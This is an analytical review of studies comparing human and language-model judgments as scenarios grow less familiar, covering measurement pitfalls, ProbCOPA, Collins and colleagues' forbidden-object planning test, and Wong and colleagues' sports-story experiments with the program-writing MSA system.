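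A *floor effect* occurs when a score is already so low that it can't fall much further. Suppose that on four-option questions, people drop from 90% correct to 70% as the stories become stranger, while a model drops from 30% to 25%. The model now does no better than guessing, yet its gap with people has shrunk from 60 points to 45. The opposite problem can occur when familiar questions are so easy that everyone gets nearly full marks, which makes the starting gap look smaller than it is. Familiar questions are most useful when models do well above chance on them and people still make some mistakes.

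Small samples inflate the measured distance between human and model answers. If everyone is equally likely to answer yes or no to a question, two groups of 100 people will still differ by chance, with an average total variation distance of about 0.06. With ten people in each group, the average is about 0.18. If fewer people answer the unfamiliar questions, the measured distance will grow even when nothing else changes. Ying and colleagues recommend comparing similar numbers of human and model answers, and those numbers should also stay the same at every level of novelty.

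The number of stories matters as much as the number of people. In the experiment with invented events, Wong and colleagues had 20 participants judge nine stories. Each half of the sample therefore contained ten people, and one odd story could shift the result. They report wide confidence intervals for the correlations, calculated by resampling participants. Resampling stories as well would show how much a result depends on which stories were chosen.

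### ProbCOPA: a gap in everyday scenarios

*Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models on ProbCOPA, a dataset of 210 inferences about everyday events. The researchers adapted it from an older test that describes a situation and asks which of two effects is more plausible. They took 105 situations and presented each effect separately. For a drought, the two effects are that the crops perished and that the water became contaminated. Participants rated how likely each effect was from 0 to 100, using a guide that matched numbers to words (16 to 34 meant "unlikely"). The researchers recruited 328 people and, after removing those who failed attention checks, had 25 to 30 ratings per inference. They also collected 30 answers per inference from each of eight reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude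 Sonnet 4.5.

The models matched people fairly well when people thought an effect was very likely or very unlikely. The match was worst in between, where people disagreed most and models rarely gave a middling answer. Kamath and colleagues measured the spread of answers with differential entropy, h = −∫ f(x) log f(x) dx, where f(x) is the density of answers at rating x. Entropy is low when answers cluster tightly, even around two distant ratings. Gemini 3's answers had lower entropy than people's on all 210 inferences, and the other models' answers almost never varied more than people's.

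Noise in the human data doesn't explain the difference. Thirty new participants rated 30 of the inferences, and their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the original averages. The new ratings were about as close to the original ones in the middle of the scale as at the ends.

The researchers also tried several ways of making the models' answers more like people's:

- Raising the temperature often produced endless random text before the answers became as varied as people's.
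- Giving the model a different persona for each answer, such as a 23-year-old barista in Ottawa, had limited effects.
- Changing the reasoning effort from low to high made no significant difference to the median answer for any of the 30 inferences tested.
- Pooling the answers of all the models brought them closer to people's, but still not as close as the new participants' answers.

One difference in procedure could have contributed. People first did five practice examples with feedback, and they saw advice on the practice screen to consider other possible effects because some situations favor more uncertain answers. The models' prompt included the guide to the scale but neither the practice nor this advice. Still, in 90 of 100 sampled chains of thought, the models discussed alternative outcomes before settling on an answer.

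ProbCOPA shows that a gap can exist even in familiar scenarios, such as droughts and flat tires. The older test, published in 2011, is also probably in most models' training data. The size of the gap depended on how uncertain people were, so a novelty series has to separate novelty from uncertainty, as it does from length. Each level of novelty needs some questions with nearly certain answers and some that leave people unsure. For both Ana's dog and Ana's otter, a researcher could ask whether the animal would have got out if Ben had closed his side, and how likely Ana is to trust Ben with it again.

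## The first test: plans and explanations with common answers forbidden

In the first part of their 2022 study, Collins and colleagues gave 28 goals, such as cleaning the dirty dishes, to people and to GPT-3. Other participants explained 28 puzzling events. Each of these prompts described a cause and its usual result, and then an exception. For example, plants die if nobody waters them, but some plants lived even though nobody watered them.

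The results are dated, because GPT-3 was a very weak model by current standards. In the notes to their published data, Collins and colleagues explain that they used a version that had not been trained to follow instructions and only continued the text it was given. But the study did measure the gap between people and a model at three levels of restriction.

### How the study worked

The researchers recruited 240 participants, 40 for each combination of task and restriction level. Each person answered seven prompts, which produced ten answers to every prompt under each restriction level. The first participants could answer however they liked. An expert then listed the concrete nouns in their answers, such as soap, water and sponge. New participants received the same prompts with the most common noun forbidden, and others received them with every listed noun forbidden. For plans, the list came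 from only the first four to seven people who answered, so it may have missed some common objects.

GPT-3 received the same prompts, each preceded by about a dozen examples. For planning prompts, each example gave a different goal with the same level of restriction, followed by a participant's plan. Collins and colleagues collected 30 outputs per prompt, asked 370 people to rate how plausible it was that a human had written each one, and kept the 20 highest-scoring outputs for each prompt.

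Finally, 393 new raters scored the answers from 1 (worst) to 7 (best). Each rater saw three prompts from the same task and level. For each prompt, they rated ten human answers and ten GPT-3 answers in random order, without knowing which were which. Each human answer received about seven ratings, and each GPT-3 answer about half as many.

### GPT-3 lost more than people did

People's answers scored higher than GPT-3's on both tasks and at every level of restriction (p < 0.001). Restrictions lowered the scores of both, although the drop for people's plans was only weakly significant (p = 0.03). GPT-3's scores fell further on both tasks, so the gap in quality widened when the first noun was forbidden and again when the rest were. The interaction between source and restriction was significant at each step.

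Collins and colleagues give the average scores only in a plot, but they list ratings for two human and two GPT-3 answers at each level for one goal (getting a sofa onto the roof of a house) and one event (the unwatered plants surviving).

| Prompt | Forbidden | Human answers | GPT-3 answers | Gap between averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofa | Nothing | 4.8, 5.3 | 3.6, 4.3 | 1.10 |
| Sofa | Pulley | 4.3, 5.1 | 3.0, 3.0 | 1.70 |
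| Sofa | Pulley, ladder, crane and others | 4.3, 5.0 | 2.7, 2.8 | 1.90 |
| Plants | Nothing | 5.0, 5.8 | 5.0, 5.3 | 0.25 |
| Plants | Cacti | 4.5, 5.2 | 4.0, 4.3 | 0.70 |
| Plants | Cacti, fake plants and others | 4.2, 4.3 | 2.7, 3.0 | 1.40 |

When nothing was forbidden, GPT-3 suggested tying a strong rope to the sofa and the roof and pulling the sofa up. Raters gave this plan 4.3. When pulleys were forbidden, one participant proposed a giant crane (5.1), while GPT-3 proposed tying a rope around the sofa and connecting it to a car (3.0), a plan that avoided pulleys but was still poor. When all the listed nouns were forbidden, a participant planned a wooden ramp with a platform every five feet (5.0), and GPT-3 suggested cutting the bottom off the sofa so that it would fit through the window (2.7).

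The plant scenario differs in that people's answers clearly got worse too. With no answers forbidden, their best explanation was that the plant was a succulent or a cactus (5.8). Under the full ban, they suggested rainforests and aquatic plants. GPT-3 started almost level with people, but under the full ban one of its explanations was that a drip system had watered the plants, which contradicts the premise that nobody had watered them. The researchers chose these answers as representative, so the table illustrates the trend but can't be used to measure its size.

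The typicality ratings provide a test of familiarity that doesn't depend on bans. They mattered more for GPT-3 than for people on plans (p < 0.001), but not on explanations. However, the scale for goals ran from things that most people do every day to "I don't see how this is even possible to do or try to do." A goal such as getting a sofa onto a roof, which is both rare and very hard, could therefore be rated high for either reason.

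For the puzzling events, participants rated how often the initial event happens and how often the usual result follows. The second rating is closer to what makes an exception strange, but the published equation has a single typicality score, and Collins and colleagues don't specify which rating it used. The lack of an effect is therefore hard to interpret.

### How far this supports the claim

The raters judged how good each answer was, not how closely GPT-3's answers resembled people's. If people's plans score about 5 and a model's score about 3, they can't be the same plans, so a growing gap in quality does imply a growing difference of some kind. But equally good answers can still differ. If GPT-3 had recommended a crane every time, while people divided evenly among cranes, ramps and ropes, the ratings might have been equal. A model could also depart from people by giving better plans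 than they do, which would count as success in a study of this kind.

The closest thing to a measure of resemblance was a rating of how plausible it was that a human had written the text. The researchers collected it only for GPT-3's outputs and used it only to discard the worst ones. This screening favored GPT-3, probably most under heavy restrictions, if that is where it produced the most nonsense. The true gap may therefore have widened more than the measured gap did.

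The statistics, however, probably make the result look more certain than it is. The equation accounts for harsh raters and for prompts that attract low scores, but not for differences between individual answers. If seven people rate the same bad plan, their scores will all tend to be low, but the equation treats them as seven separate pieces of evidence. It also assumes that a restriction lowers scores by the same amount on every prompt, and the results for the sofa and the plants suggest otherwise.

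Each rater saw only one level of restriction, which could also have affected the scores. Someone who reads only plans for washing dishes without soap, water or a sponge may become more lenient. If they are equally lenient toward all the answers, the gap stays the same. But a rater who uses the whole scale even when the answers are similar in quality could make a small gap look large.

The most serious difficulty is that forbidding nouns makes the prompt longer and requires the model to obey a negative instruction, as well as making the task less familiar. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured how often a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, breaks such instructions. Rana gave it prompts with a natural one-word answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France, and told it not to use that word. The model broke the ban in 5% of samples when it would otherwise have given the word less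 than 20% of the time, and in 44% when it would otherwise have given it at least 80% of the time. Collins and colleagues forbade the nouns that people used most, which a model would probably also use often without a ban. Because raters gave each answer a single score, we can't tell how much GPT-3's score fell because it broke bans and how much because its ideas were bad.

A long list of bans may add to the difficulty. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested 15 models on combinations of constraints. When a letter was forbidden, models used it almost immediately or not at all, so how the answer began seems to have mattered more than the number of other instructions.

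Models break fewer bans on what they can say when they use reasoning. In *Don't Say It!* (2026), Candussio, Padovani and colleagues had models play Taboo, a game in which a player describes a word without using a list of related words, with 194 Italian cards. The model gpt-oss-20b followed the rules on 72.2% of cards with reasoning switched off and 97.4% with it on. If the first test were repeated with a current reasoning model, broken bans would probably account for less of any gap between models and people.

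A simple control would separate these effects by forbidding objects that nobody had mentioned, such as a trombone, a passport and a hedge. These prompts would be as long as the originals and contain as much negation, but they would still allow soap and water. If GPT-3's plans still got worse, unfamiliarity would not be the reason.

### Later versions of the test

We found no later study that repeats this design with models from 2025 or 2026. Similar studies all omit an essential part of it, usually the human participants.

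*MacGyver* (Tian, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) came closest in subject matter and cited the 2022 study as similar work. GPT-4 wrote everyday problems and then made them harder, first by adding details that ruled out an earlier solution and then by adding useless objects. One problem was to heat a leftover pizza in a hotel room using an iron, a kettle, foil and a few other things. On 323 of the finished problems, a randomly chosen human answer was correct 65.1% of the time, while most of the models were correct 35% to 42% of the time. But people answered only the finished problems, so the comparison can't show whether the gap grew as the problems got harder.

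Two other findings from Tian and colleagues help to interpret the earlier study. First, they examined 200 of GPT-4's infeasible solutions and found that the most common error was using a tool in a physically impossible way (42.4%). Ignoring a stated constraint was much less common (9.5%), although another 16.9% involved tools that weren't available. This suggests that, at least for GPT-4, misjudging what was physically possible was a bigger problem than ignoring instructions. Second, people did better on household problems, while GPT-4 did better on gardening, farming and fishing. Here the model did relatively well on problems that were unfamiliar to people. Most participants probably knew little about aphids, for example, but GPT-4 had been trained on text about them.

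*Benchmarking Language Model Creativity* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also tested models under a growing list of bans, but it used programming problems and added the bans one at a time. After GPT-4 wrote a program to solve a problem, the researchers banned one technique it had used, such as a loop, and repeated the process up to five times. The share of GPT-4's programs that worked fell from 16.1% with no bans to 2.1% with five. The share that both worked and obeyed the bans reached zero with four bans.

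People were clearly ahead of GPT-4 only under the first few bans, so the gap eventually narrowed. This is poor evidence against the claim, for three reasons. GPT-4's score could not fall any further. Only 97 of the original 199 problems had versions with five bans, so the problems changed along with the restrictions. And the human solutions came from an online archive and were not written under the bans, so the human decline presumably reflects how few of them happened to avoid the forbidden techniques.

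*Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the same method on problems from *MacGyver*, forbidding ideas from the model's previous answers over three rounds. GPT-4o rated the quality of the answers from 0 to 1, and the score for a small open model, OLMo-7B-Instruct, fell from 0.620 to 0.555. Asking the model for an original answer, with nothing forbidden, lowered the score slightly more, to 0.548. So a drop after a ban does not necessarily come from losing the usual solution. The study did not test people under the same bans.

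*CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) tested the most recent models but included no human answers. It gave ten models about 14,000 household problems that called for an unusual use of an object, such as opening a sealed box with the tip of a key. GPT-5.2 chose the intended object in 52% of the problems, but chose both the intended object and the right part of it in only 18%. Scores were lower across the models when the intended use was rarer, and instructing GPT-5.2 to reason step by step made almost no difference to its results.

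This looks like the pattern that Collins and colleagues found, but people's scores might drop just as much on the rarer uses. GPT-5.2 also supplied the intended answers, and other language-model checks were meant to rule out better tools in the scene. The answer key is probably least reliable for strange uses, where reasonable people could disagree about the best tool, so some of the "errors" may be good ideas.

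Researchers have done less follow-up work on explanations. In *UNcommonsense Reasoning*, Zhao, Chiu and colleagues (2023) collected explanations of unlikely outcomes from people and models, and found that the best were those that people wrote and a model then improved. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared reasoning models with 120 people who chose between two explanations. Its items came from short commonsense stories and did not include a series of increasingly unfamiliar scenarios.

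The original study would be easy to repeat because Collins and colleagues published their prompts and all the human and GPT-3 answers. A researcher could collect answers from a current model and have new raters score them alongside the old human ones. To measure fit as well, the researcher could record the main object or idea in each answer and compare how often people and the model used it. Ten human answers per prompt are too few for a precise comparison, so the researcher would need more participants. The researcher would also need some new prompts, because the originals have been online since 2022 and current models may have trained on the answers.

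## The second test: sports stories with missing details and added events

The second test directly measures how well models match human judgments, using a set of sports stories that Wong and colleagues called the Model Olympics. These stories extend the tug-of-war problems that Goodman, Tenenbaum and Gerstenberg described in 2014, in which people read who had beaten whom and then judged an athlete's strength.

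### Three sports and eight questions

Each story describes a sport, reports the results of several matches and includes questions about the athletes. In tug-of-war and canoe racing, the results depend on strength, which stays the same all day, and effort, which can change from one match to the next. In biathlon, which combines skiing with rifle shooting, shooting accuracy takes the place of effort.

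The researchers prepared 16 patterns of results. Twelve came from the earlier tug-of-war problems, and the other four included flukes that conflicted with the rest of the evidence. For each sport, the researchers drew six patterns at random and filled in gender-neutral names, making 18 stories in total.

Participants answered eight questions after each story: three about how strong particular athletes were, three about how much effort the same athletes had made (or how well they had shot) in a particular match, and two about who would win a new match and by how much. They answered each question with five clicks on a scale, all in one place if they were sure or split between two places if they were torn.

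In Experiment 1, 78 people read detailed descriptions of the sports. The tug-of-war description explained that a team's pull is the total of what its members pull, and that most people make a moderately high effort most of the time. In Experiment 2, 80 people read about the same results with a brief description that mentioned strength and effort but gave little detail about how they vary or combine. Each participant judged two stories from each sport, so roughly 25 people judged each story.

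Experiment 3 kept the brief descriptions and added one event to each story. A separate group of 20 people wrote the events. After reading a story and answering its questions, they acted as sports commentators and added a detail that would change their own prediction about a new match. One wrote that Kay had slept too little and could barely stay awake during the race. Another wrote that Quinn was a newcomer who had spent far less time on the water than anyone else. Twenty new participants then judged nine of the extended stories, five about tug-of-war and four about canoe racing.

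### Peyton's three defeats

In one tug-of-war story, Peyton loses three matches with three different partners.

| Match | Losing pair | Winning pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Peyton and Avery | Blake and Casey |
| 2 | Peyton and Blake | Avery and Casey |
| 3 | Peyton and Casey | Avery and Blake |

Avery, Blake and Casey each win twice and lose once, and each loses only when paired with Peyton, so Peyton is probably weak. Low effort could also explain the defeats, but Peyton would have had to slack off in three separate matches, whereas weakness alone would explain all three.

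A simplified calculation shows how strong this evidence is. Suppose that each athlete is either strong or weak, with even odds, and that the pair with more strong members wins. If the pairs are equal, effort decides the match, and each side has an even chance. There are 16 possible combinations of strong and weak athletes, and the three results are impossible under ten of them. The other six make the results more or less likely:

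| Who is strong | Chance of these three results |
|---|---|
| Avery, Blake and Casey | 1 |
| Avery and Blake only | 1/4 |
| Avery and Casey only | 1/4 |
| Blake and Casey only | 1/4 |
| Nobody | 1/8 |
| All four | 1/8 |

The chances add up to 2. Peyton is strong only in the last row, so the probability that Peyton is strong is (1/8)/2 = 1/16, or about 6%. The rows where Avery is strong add up to 13/8, so the probability that Avery is strong is (13/8)/2 = 13/16, or about 81%. The probability is the same for Blake and Casey.

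These estimates also constrain the predictions. In one question, Peyton and Avery compete against Blake and a new athlete, Gale. If Gale is equally likely to be strong or weak, Peyton's pair has a 5/16 chance of winning, or about 31%. The other prediction question swaps Avery and Blake. The evidence about those two is symmetrical, so the answer should again be about 31%. Someone who rates Avery and Blake as equally strong but gives very different answers to the two predictions is inconsistent. Wong and colleagues asked eight related questions about each story, rather than one as in the earlier experiments, to see whether people's answers were consistent in this way.

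Nobody knows how strong Peyton really is, so the study can't score answers as right or wrong. The closest thing it has to a standard is a program the researchers wrote by hand for each sport. These programs use the same principle as the calculation above but let strength and effort take many values.

### Which systems came closest to people

Wong and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-70B with and without a chain of thought before its answer. They compared it with their Model Synthesis Architecture (MSA), a program-writing system that also uses Llama, and with their hand-written programs and the human agreement ceiling.

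| System | Experiments 1 and 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|
| MSA | About as close to people as people were to one another | About as close to people as people were to one another |
| Hand-written programs | Generally closer to people than Llama | Not tested |
| Llama, answering directly | Generally further from people than the MSA, but about level on biathlon | Substantially further from people than the MSA |
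| Llama, with chain of thought | Generally further from people than the MSA, but about level on biathlon | Substantially further from people than the MSA |

Experiment 3 omitted the hand-written programs because they could not represent an energy drink or a bad night's sleep. The two versions of Llama often resembled each other more than they resembled people. Writing out a chain of thought therefore didn't remove the difference between Llama and people, though Llama-3.1-70B is not a reasoning model.

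The correlations rest on few data points. Wong and colleagues calculated R² separately for each sport and type of question, and the four canoe stories in Experiment 3 contain only eight predictions in total. An R² of 0.64 on eight unrelated predictions would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05 to 0.93. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because each story supplies two of the predictions.

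The comparison of full distributions has a different weakness. Each run of Llama gave five answers to a question, as each participant did, and Llama could see its earlier answers about the story when it wrote each new one. Each program the MSA wrote produced 1,000 samples, or 500 in Experiment 3. Because small samples inflate the measured distance, this difference alone could make the MSA look closer to people. Llama's answers were often closer together than the programs' samples, and Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the five-answer procedure could be the reason. The correlations between average ratings are less open to this objection, and they show a similar pattern.

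### Canoes, tug-of-war and biathlon

The MSA outperformed Llama by more in canoe racing than in tug-of-war. Only the tug-of-war problems had appeared in earlier research, so Wong and colleagues suggest that the language models may have performed poorly in the less familiar setting, while explicit programs handled it.

This is the study's best evidence about familiarity to the model, but the stories weren't matched across sports. The researchers drew the six patterns of results separately for each sport, so the canoe stories may have contained more of the flukes. If Llama handles flukes badly, it would then look worse on canoe racing regardless of how familiar the sport was. People also always read about tug-of-war first, then canoe racing, then biathlon, so they had practiced on two or more stories before the canoe stories, while Llama had not. Using the same six patterns for all three sports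 and shuffling the order of the sports would remove both problems.

Biathlon is the exception, because Llama matched people there about as well as the MSA and the hand-written programs did. Participants consistently reported that they didn't know the sport, so the gap should have been widest there if it depended on what is unfamiliar to people.

Wong and colleagues suggest that differences in knowledge may explain this result. Llama's training data probably included plenty about biathlon, and the MSA draws on the same knowledge because Llama generates its programs. Participants who had never watched the sport may have reasoned about it differently from both. The hand-written program could have failed to match their judgments for the same reason, since researchers who understood biathlon wrote it. This account fits Experiment 2 better than Experiment 1. In Experiment 1, participants had to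 spend at least 15 seconds on a page explaining the sport and saw the explanation again with each story, so they needed less outside knowledge.

The systems may also have tied because people who don't know a sport may give noisier answers, which would limit how much more closely a better system could match them. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to compare each system with the human agreement ceiling for biathlon alone, and ask participants how they thought skiing and shooting combined.

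The experiments originally included a fourth sport, synchronized diving. Wong and colleagues dropped it because participants seemed confused and their answers hardly correlated with one another. That was reasonable, since there was no consensus for a model to match. But it left the study without results for the sport people found hardest to reason about, which would have been the most useful for testing the effect of unfamiliarity.

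### Overreacting to a single result

Where Llama's answers differed most from people's, it often seemed to give too much weight to one surprising result. In one biathlon story, athletes Q and L lost to N in the second round but beat N in the other four. Both versions of Llama gave more weight than people did to the possibility that Q and L were weak. They mostly rated N as the stronger athlete and tended to predict that N's team would win the next round.

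Suppose the better side wins three out of four rounds. Each win multiplies the odds that Q and L are better by three, and each loss divides them by three. Four wins and one loss take even odds to 27 to 1 in their favor. A sensible reader would attribute the loss mostly to bad shooting in that round, which is why the stories include questions about accuracy in a particular round as well as lasting strength.

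Both versions of Llama made the same kind of error on a canoe story, in which A's team usually beat C's but lost once. People rated C well below average, but both versions rated C as particularly strong and expected C's team to win a rematch.

This suggests how the models might be going wrong. A person or program that estimates strength from all the results at once will discount a fluke, but a model that responds to whatever stands out in the text may not. Wong and colleagues call the analysis tentative, and it is based on reading individual cases, without a count of how often the error occurred.

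It also doesn't tie the error to unfamiliarity. Both examples come from Experiments 1 and 2, which had no added events, and one is about biathlon, where Llama did as well as the MSA overall. A fluke is surprising within a story, but sports writers often tell stories about underdogs who win once, so Llama could make this mistake even about a very familiar sport.

The error could, however, explain why Llama did so badly in Experiment 3. The added events were meant to change people's predictions, so every story contained one sentence that stood out. If Llama overreacts to such sentences, its predictions will differ from people's whether the event is common or bizarre. Testing this would require stories with a routine event, such as an athlete changing shoes, and stories with a strange event that should affect the result about as much.

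### Why the experiments don't form a novelty series

Wong and colleagues designed the three experiments to require increasing amounts of background knowledge. The last one changed much more than novelty, so the three don't form a simple progression from familiar to unfamiliar.

| | Experiments 1 and 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18 | 9 |
| Sports | Tug-of-war, canoe racing, biathlon | Tug-of-war, canoe racing |
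| Matches | Only pairs against pairs | Some between single athletes |
| Question about strength | Rank among 100 random athletes | How strong the athlete is |
| Question about effort | Percentage of maximum effort | How much effort the athlete made |
| Added events | None | One per story |
| Examples shown to the MSA | Stories without added events | Stories with added events |

Many of the differences arose because the researchers ran Experiment 3 as a pilot before the other two, but some still affect what its results mean.

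Experiment 3 left out biathlon, the sport where the MSA had no lead. The MSA's average lead across sports would therefore look bigger in Experiment 3 than in the first two experiments, even if nothing had changed for tug-of-war and canoe racing. A fair comparison between Experiments 2 and 3 uses only those two sports.

The matches between single athletes probably support the claim. When one athlete beats another, no partner shares the credit, so the evidence is easier to interpret. If Llama matched people less well on these easier stories, difficulty can't be the reason. But easier stories may have made people agree more or helped the MSA, and either could have increased the MSA's lead.

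The effect of the new wording is harder to determine. "How strong" has no definite meaning, unlike a rank among 100 random athletes, so people might use the scale differently from a model even if their underlying estimates of the athlete are the same.

The criteria for choosing events make for clean stories, but they create a further problem by favoring events that a short program can represent easily, by adding one variable for one athlete. The commentators wrote 81 events, and Wong and colleagues kept nine. They first removed events longer than a sentence and events from participants who hadn't changed their own predictions in the requested direction, who seemed to have used a language model or who had given spam answers. From the rest, they picked events that concerned a single athlete and a single new fact, which excluded rain because it affects everyone.

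The surviving events are not very unusual either, since tiredness, inexperience and pulled muscles are all ordinary in sport. Any novelty lies in how an event combines with the results. In one story, Kay beats Avery but pulls a muscle, which limits how hard Kay can pull afterward. A later defeat should then count less against Kay's strength, while the win over Avery should still count in full. This takes careful reasoning about the order of events, which could be hard for a model even if nothing in the story is unfamiliar.

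The comparison between Experiments 1 and 2 is far better controlled, because the results and questions stayed the same. Wong and colleagues describe no increase in Llama's distance from people between the two. They did find that people's answers changed more for canoe racing than for the other sports, apparently because people who had to fill in the details imagined other ways strength and effort could affect a race. The MSA's answers barely changed. Its canoe ratings in the two experiments had an R² of 0.99 for strength, 0.92 for effort and 0.98 for predictions. So a system can closely match people's average answers and still miss how those answers change when information is removed.

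### A bigger lead is not the same as a wider gap

The MSA's lead over Llama was largest in Experiment 3, but this doesn't by itself show that the gap between Llama and people widened. If Llama's R² with people were 0.60 in both of two experiments while the MSA's rose from 0.70 to 0.78, the MSA's lead would nearly double even though Llama was no further from people than before.

In every experiment, the MSA saw worked examples about other sports, each with a finished program, while Llama on its own got only the participants' instructions and the story. The researchers gave the MSA extra help in Experiment 3. They wrote new examples that showed how to handle added events, and they supplied ready-made functions for expressing before and after because the programs often mishandled time, for instance by failing to carry an injury forward into later matches. Llama alone might also have done better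 if it had seen a few worked answers to stories with added events.

A good reply is that the MSA had little room to improve, because in Experiments 1 and 2 it was already about as close to people as people were to one another. If it stayed near this ceiling throughout, its growing lead must mean that Llama fell further below the ceiling. But this reply depends on how accurately the ceiling is estimated, and in Experiment 3 the estimate comes from comparing groups of ten people on nine stories. Wong and colleagues don't report testing whether Llama's shortfall relative to people increased from one experiment to the next.

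Wong and colleagues describe the result with different emphasis in two abstracts. In a one-page abstract for the 2025 conference of the Cognitive Science Society, they wrote that the MSA captured features of human reasoning that the language models missed, "especially for very novel scenarios". In the abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version, they reported only that the MSA beat the language model across all experiments. In that version, they describe the experiments as progressively more open-ended, which fits the design better than "novel" because the clearest change is that readers have to work out more for themselves.

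These results are all from a 2024 language model. Wu and colleagues have since found that larger and more recent models generally match human judgments better, so a current model might close some or all of the gap in Experiment 3. Wong and colleagues said they were preparing an extended version and withholding the full set of stories in the meantime to keep it out of models' training data. No extended version with other models or new stories seems to have appeared yet.

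Much of the human data for a better test may already exist. Before the commentators wrote anything, they answered all eight questions about the original stories. The 81 events mean there were about nine commentators per story, a small sample but a usable start. A researcher could give the nine stories to several models, with and without the added event, and measure how far each model's answers are from people's. The matches, sports and questions would be the same in both versions, so any extra distance would have to come from the added sentence.

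## Adding explicit structure: programs that model the scenario

Wong and colleagues built the MSA to test their idea that people reason with small mental models. If people do, a system that works the same way should make similar judgments, even in new situations. The MSA matched people's judgments better than Llama alone did on most of the sports stories, but Llama also wrote the MSA's programs, so unfamiliar material could still cause errors. Whether programs help in new situations depends on which steps rely on Llama's training data.

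### A small model for each situation

Someone predicting a canoe race could consider the rowers' strength, last night's sleep, the wind, a quarrel between teammates and much else. Nobody can consider everything. Ten yes-or-no facts can combine in 1,024 ways, and fifty can combine in more than a quadrillion. Wong and colleagues propose that people pick out the few facts that seem relevant and build a model from those alone:

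P(A | τ, K) ≈ P(A | M)

Here A is the answer, τ is the story with its questions, K is everything the person knows, and M is the small model. The approximation is good if M contains whatever would have changed the answer. As evidence that people do something like this, Wong and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues (2022), who found that people plan with simplified representations of a task.

Under this hypothesis, people may recall by pattern matching that tired rowers are slow, much as a language model would. They then use the model they have built to work out what tiredness implies about this particular race. The MSA copies both steps, using Llama to find what is relevant and a probabilistic program to do the reasoning.

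A *probabilistic program* is code that states how uncertain quantities produce observations, so that a computer can infer the quantities from what was observed. For tug-of-war, the code might draw a random strength for each athlete and a random effort for each match, then name the side that pulls harder as the winner. Running it once produces an imaginary tournament. To work backward from the results in the story, the MSA uses *rejection sampling*. It runs the program many times, discards every run with different results, and examines the rest. In the simplified version of Peyton's three defeats, about one run in eight would reproduce all three results. Out of 8,000 runs, about 1,000 would remain, and Peyton would be strong in about 60 of them, roughly the 1 in 16 calculated earlier.

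Wong and colleagues suggest two reasons why such programs might match people better than Llama does. First, all eight of a program's answers about a story come from the same set of imaginary tournaments, so they can't contradict one another, whereas nothing forces Llama's answers to agree. Second, a program's answers depend on causes and probabilities rather than on wording, so the calculation would be the same if the athletes were pushing wheelbarrows instead of paddling canoes.

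The second reason explains why programs might help with unfamiliar scenarios in particular. If little has been written about wheelbarrow racing, the language model may make mistakes when deciding what matters and turning it into code, but the lack of writing has no further effect once the program exists.

### From a story to a program

The MSA works in five steps. In the story about Kay's pulled muscle, they go as follows:

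1. **Parse the story.** Llama translates each result, event and question into a line of code. Kay's injury becomes a condition that Kay pulled a shoulder muscle in match 1 and beat Avery in match 1. These lines use functions that don't exist yet, such as one for whether an athlete has pulled a muscle.
2. **Retrieve relevant background.** Llama describes in plain English how the quantities in the story behave. It might write that such injuries are rare, that they affect later matches, and that stronger athletes tend to try harder.
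3. **Draw a dependency graph.** Llama lists the quantities and what each depends on. An athlete's pull depends on strength, effort and any earlier injury, a team's pull depends on its members', and the result depends on the teams'.
4. **Write the program.** Llama turns the description and the graph into code that defines the missing functions.
5. **Infer the answers.** The computer runs the program by rejection sampling and returns a distribution of answers to each question.

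Llama produces only one parse, but it drafts eight background descriptions with their graphs, scores them and keeps the best. It then writes a program, which the system accepts if it runs and returns answers, without testing at this stage whether the program makes sense. Each run of the process produces one simulated participant, and Wong and colleagues created ten for each story.

Wong and colleagues included the dependency graph because they found that the code followed the description less accurately without it. They expect better models to need it less, so including it isn't necessarily a claim about how people think.

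The simulated participants can differ as early as the first step, parsing the story. For a story in which Kay slept badly and could barely stay awake, one parse recorded both facts and another recorded only the lack of sleep. Llama also has to invent numbers. In one canoe program, the chance of low effort was 5% for strong athletes, 20% for average ones and 80% for weak ones. No participant supplied those figures, and someone who expects weak athletes to try hard would choose very different ones.

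### Kay's shoulder

One of the MSA's programs gives every athlete a 5% chance of pulling a shoulder muscle in any match. An injured athlete's strength then counts for 70% of its usual value:

pull = strength × 0.7 × effort / 100

The 0.7 applies only when there is an injury. If Kay has a strength of 60 and makes 80% effort, the pull is 60 × 0.8 = 48 when healthy and 60 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 33.6 when injured.

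Under the same formula, an injury changes what a later defeat shows about Kay's strength. Suppose Kay makes 80% effort and loses to an opponent who pulls 40. The defeat shows that Kay's strength is at most 50 if Kay was healthy, but only that it is at most 71 if Kay was injured, because an injured Kay needs more strength to pull the same amount. The formula already implies that injuries excuse defeats, so nobody had to write a separate rule for this.

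The comment beside the code refers only to previous matches, but the function that checks for injuries has a name ending in "inclusive", which suggests that it also counts the current match. If so, the program treats Kay as already weakened while beating Avery, which makes the win look more impressive than it should.

The program also allows for injuries that the story never mentions. After three matches, each of the other athletes has a 1 − 0.95³ = 14% chance of having pulled a muscle. Most readers would probably assume that a commentator who reported Kay's injury would have reported anyone else's, and conclude that the others were uninjured. The program leaves out this inference because it doesn't model how the commentator chooses what to report.

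Rare events also make the calculation slow. Kay is injured in the first match in only one run in 20, and wins that match in at most about half of those runs. Collecting 500 usable runs therefore takes at least 20,000 attempts, before the program checks any other results. This is why Wong and colleagues collected fewer samples for the stories with added events.

### Where the MSA struggled

The MSA had trouble at the steps where familiarity could matter. Its programs often stayed too close to the examples in its prompt. Llama could rearrange the parts of those examples to suit a new sport but struggled to invent new parts.

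The MSA struggled most clearly with time. None of the original examples put events in order, so it had trouble with comments such as one that Kai was fast until he rolled his ankle in match 4. It could use functions for before and after once the researchers supplied them, but it struggled to write such functions itself. This is a kind of failure on unfamiliar material, although it occurred when the MSA was writing the program rather than answering the questions.

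Some errors don't stop a program from running. In the story about Quinn, who was new to canoe racing, Llama described an inexperienced racer as *probably* less strong, but the code defined one as someone whose effort and strength both fall below a threshold. This makes a strong newcomer impossible. A mistake in one definition can distort all the answers about Quinn, even if they are consistent with one another.

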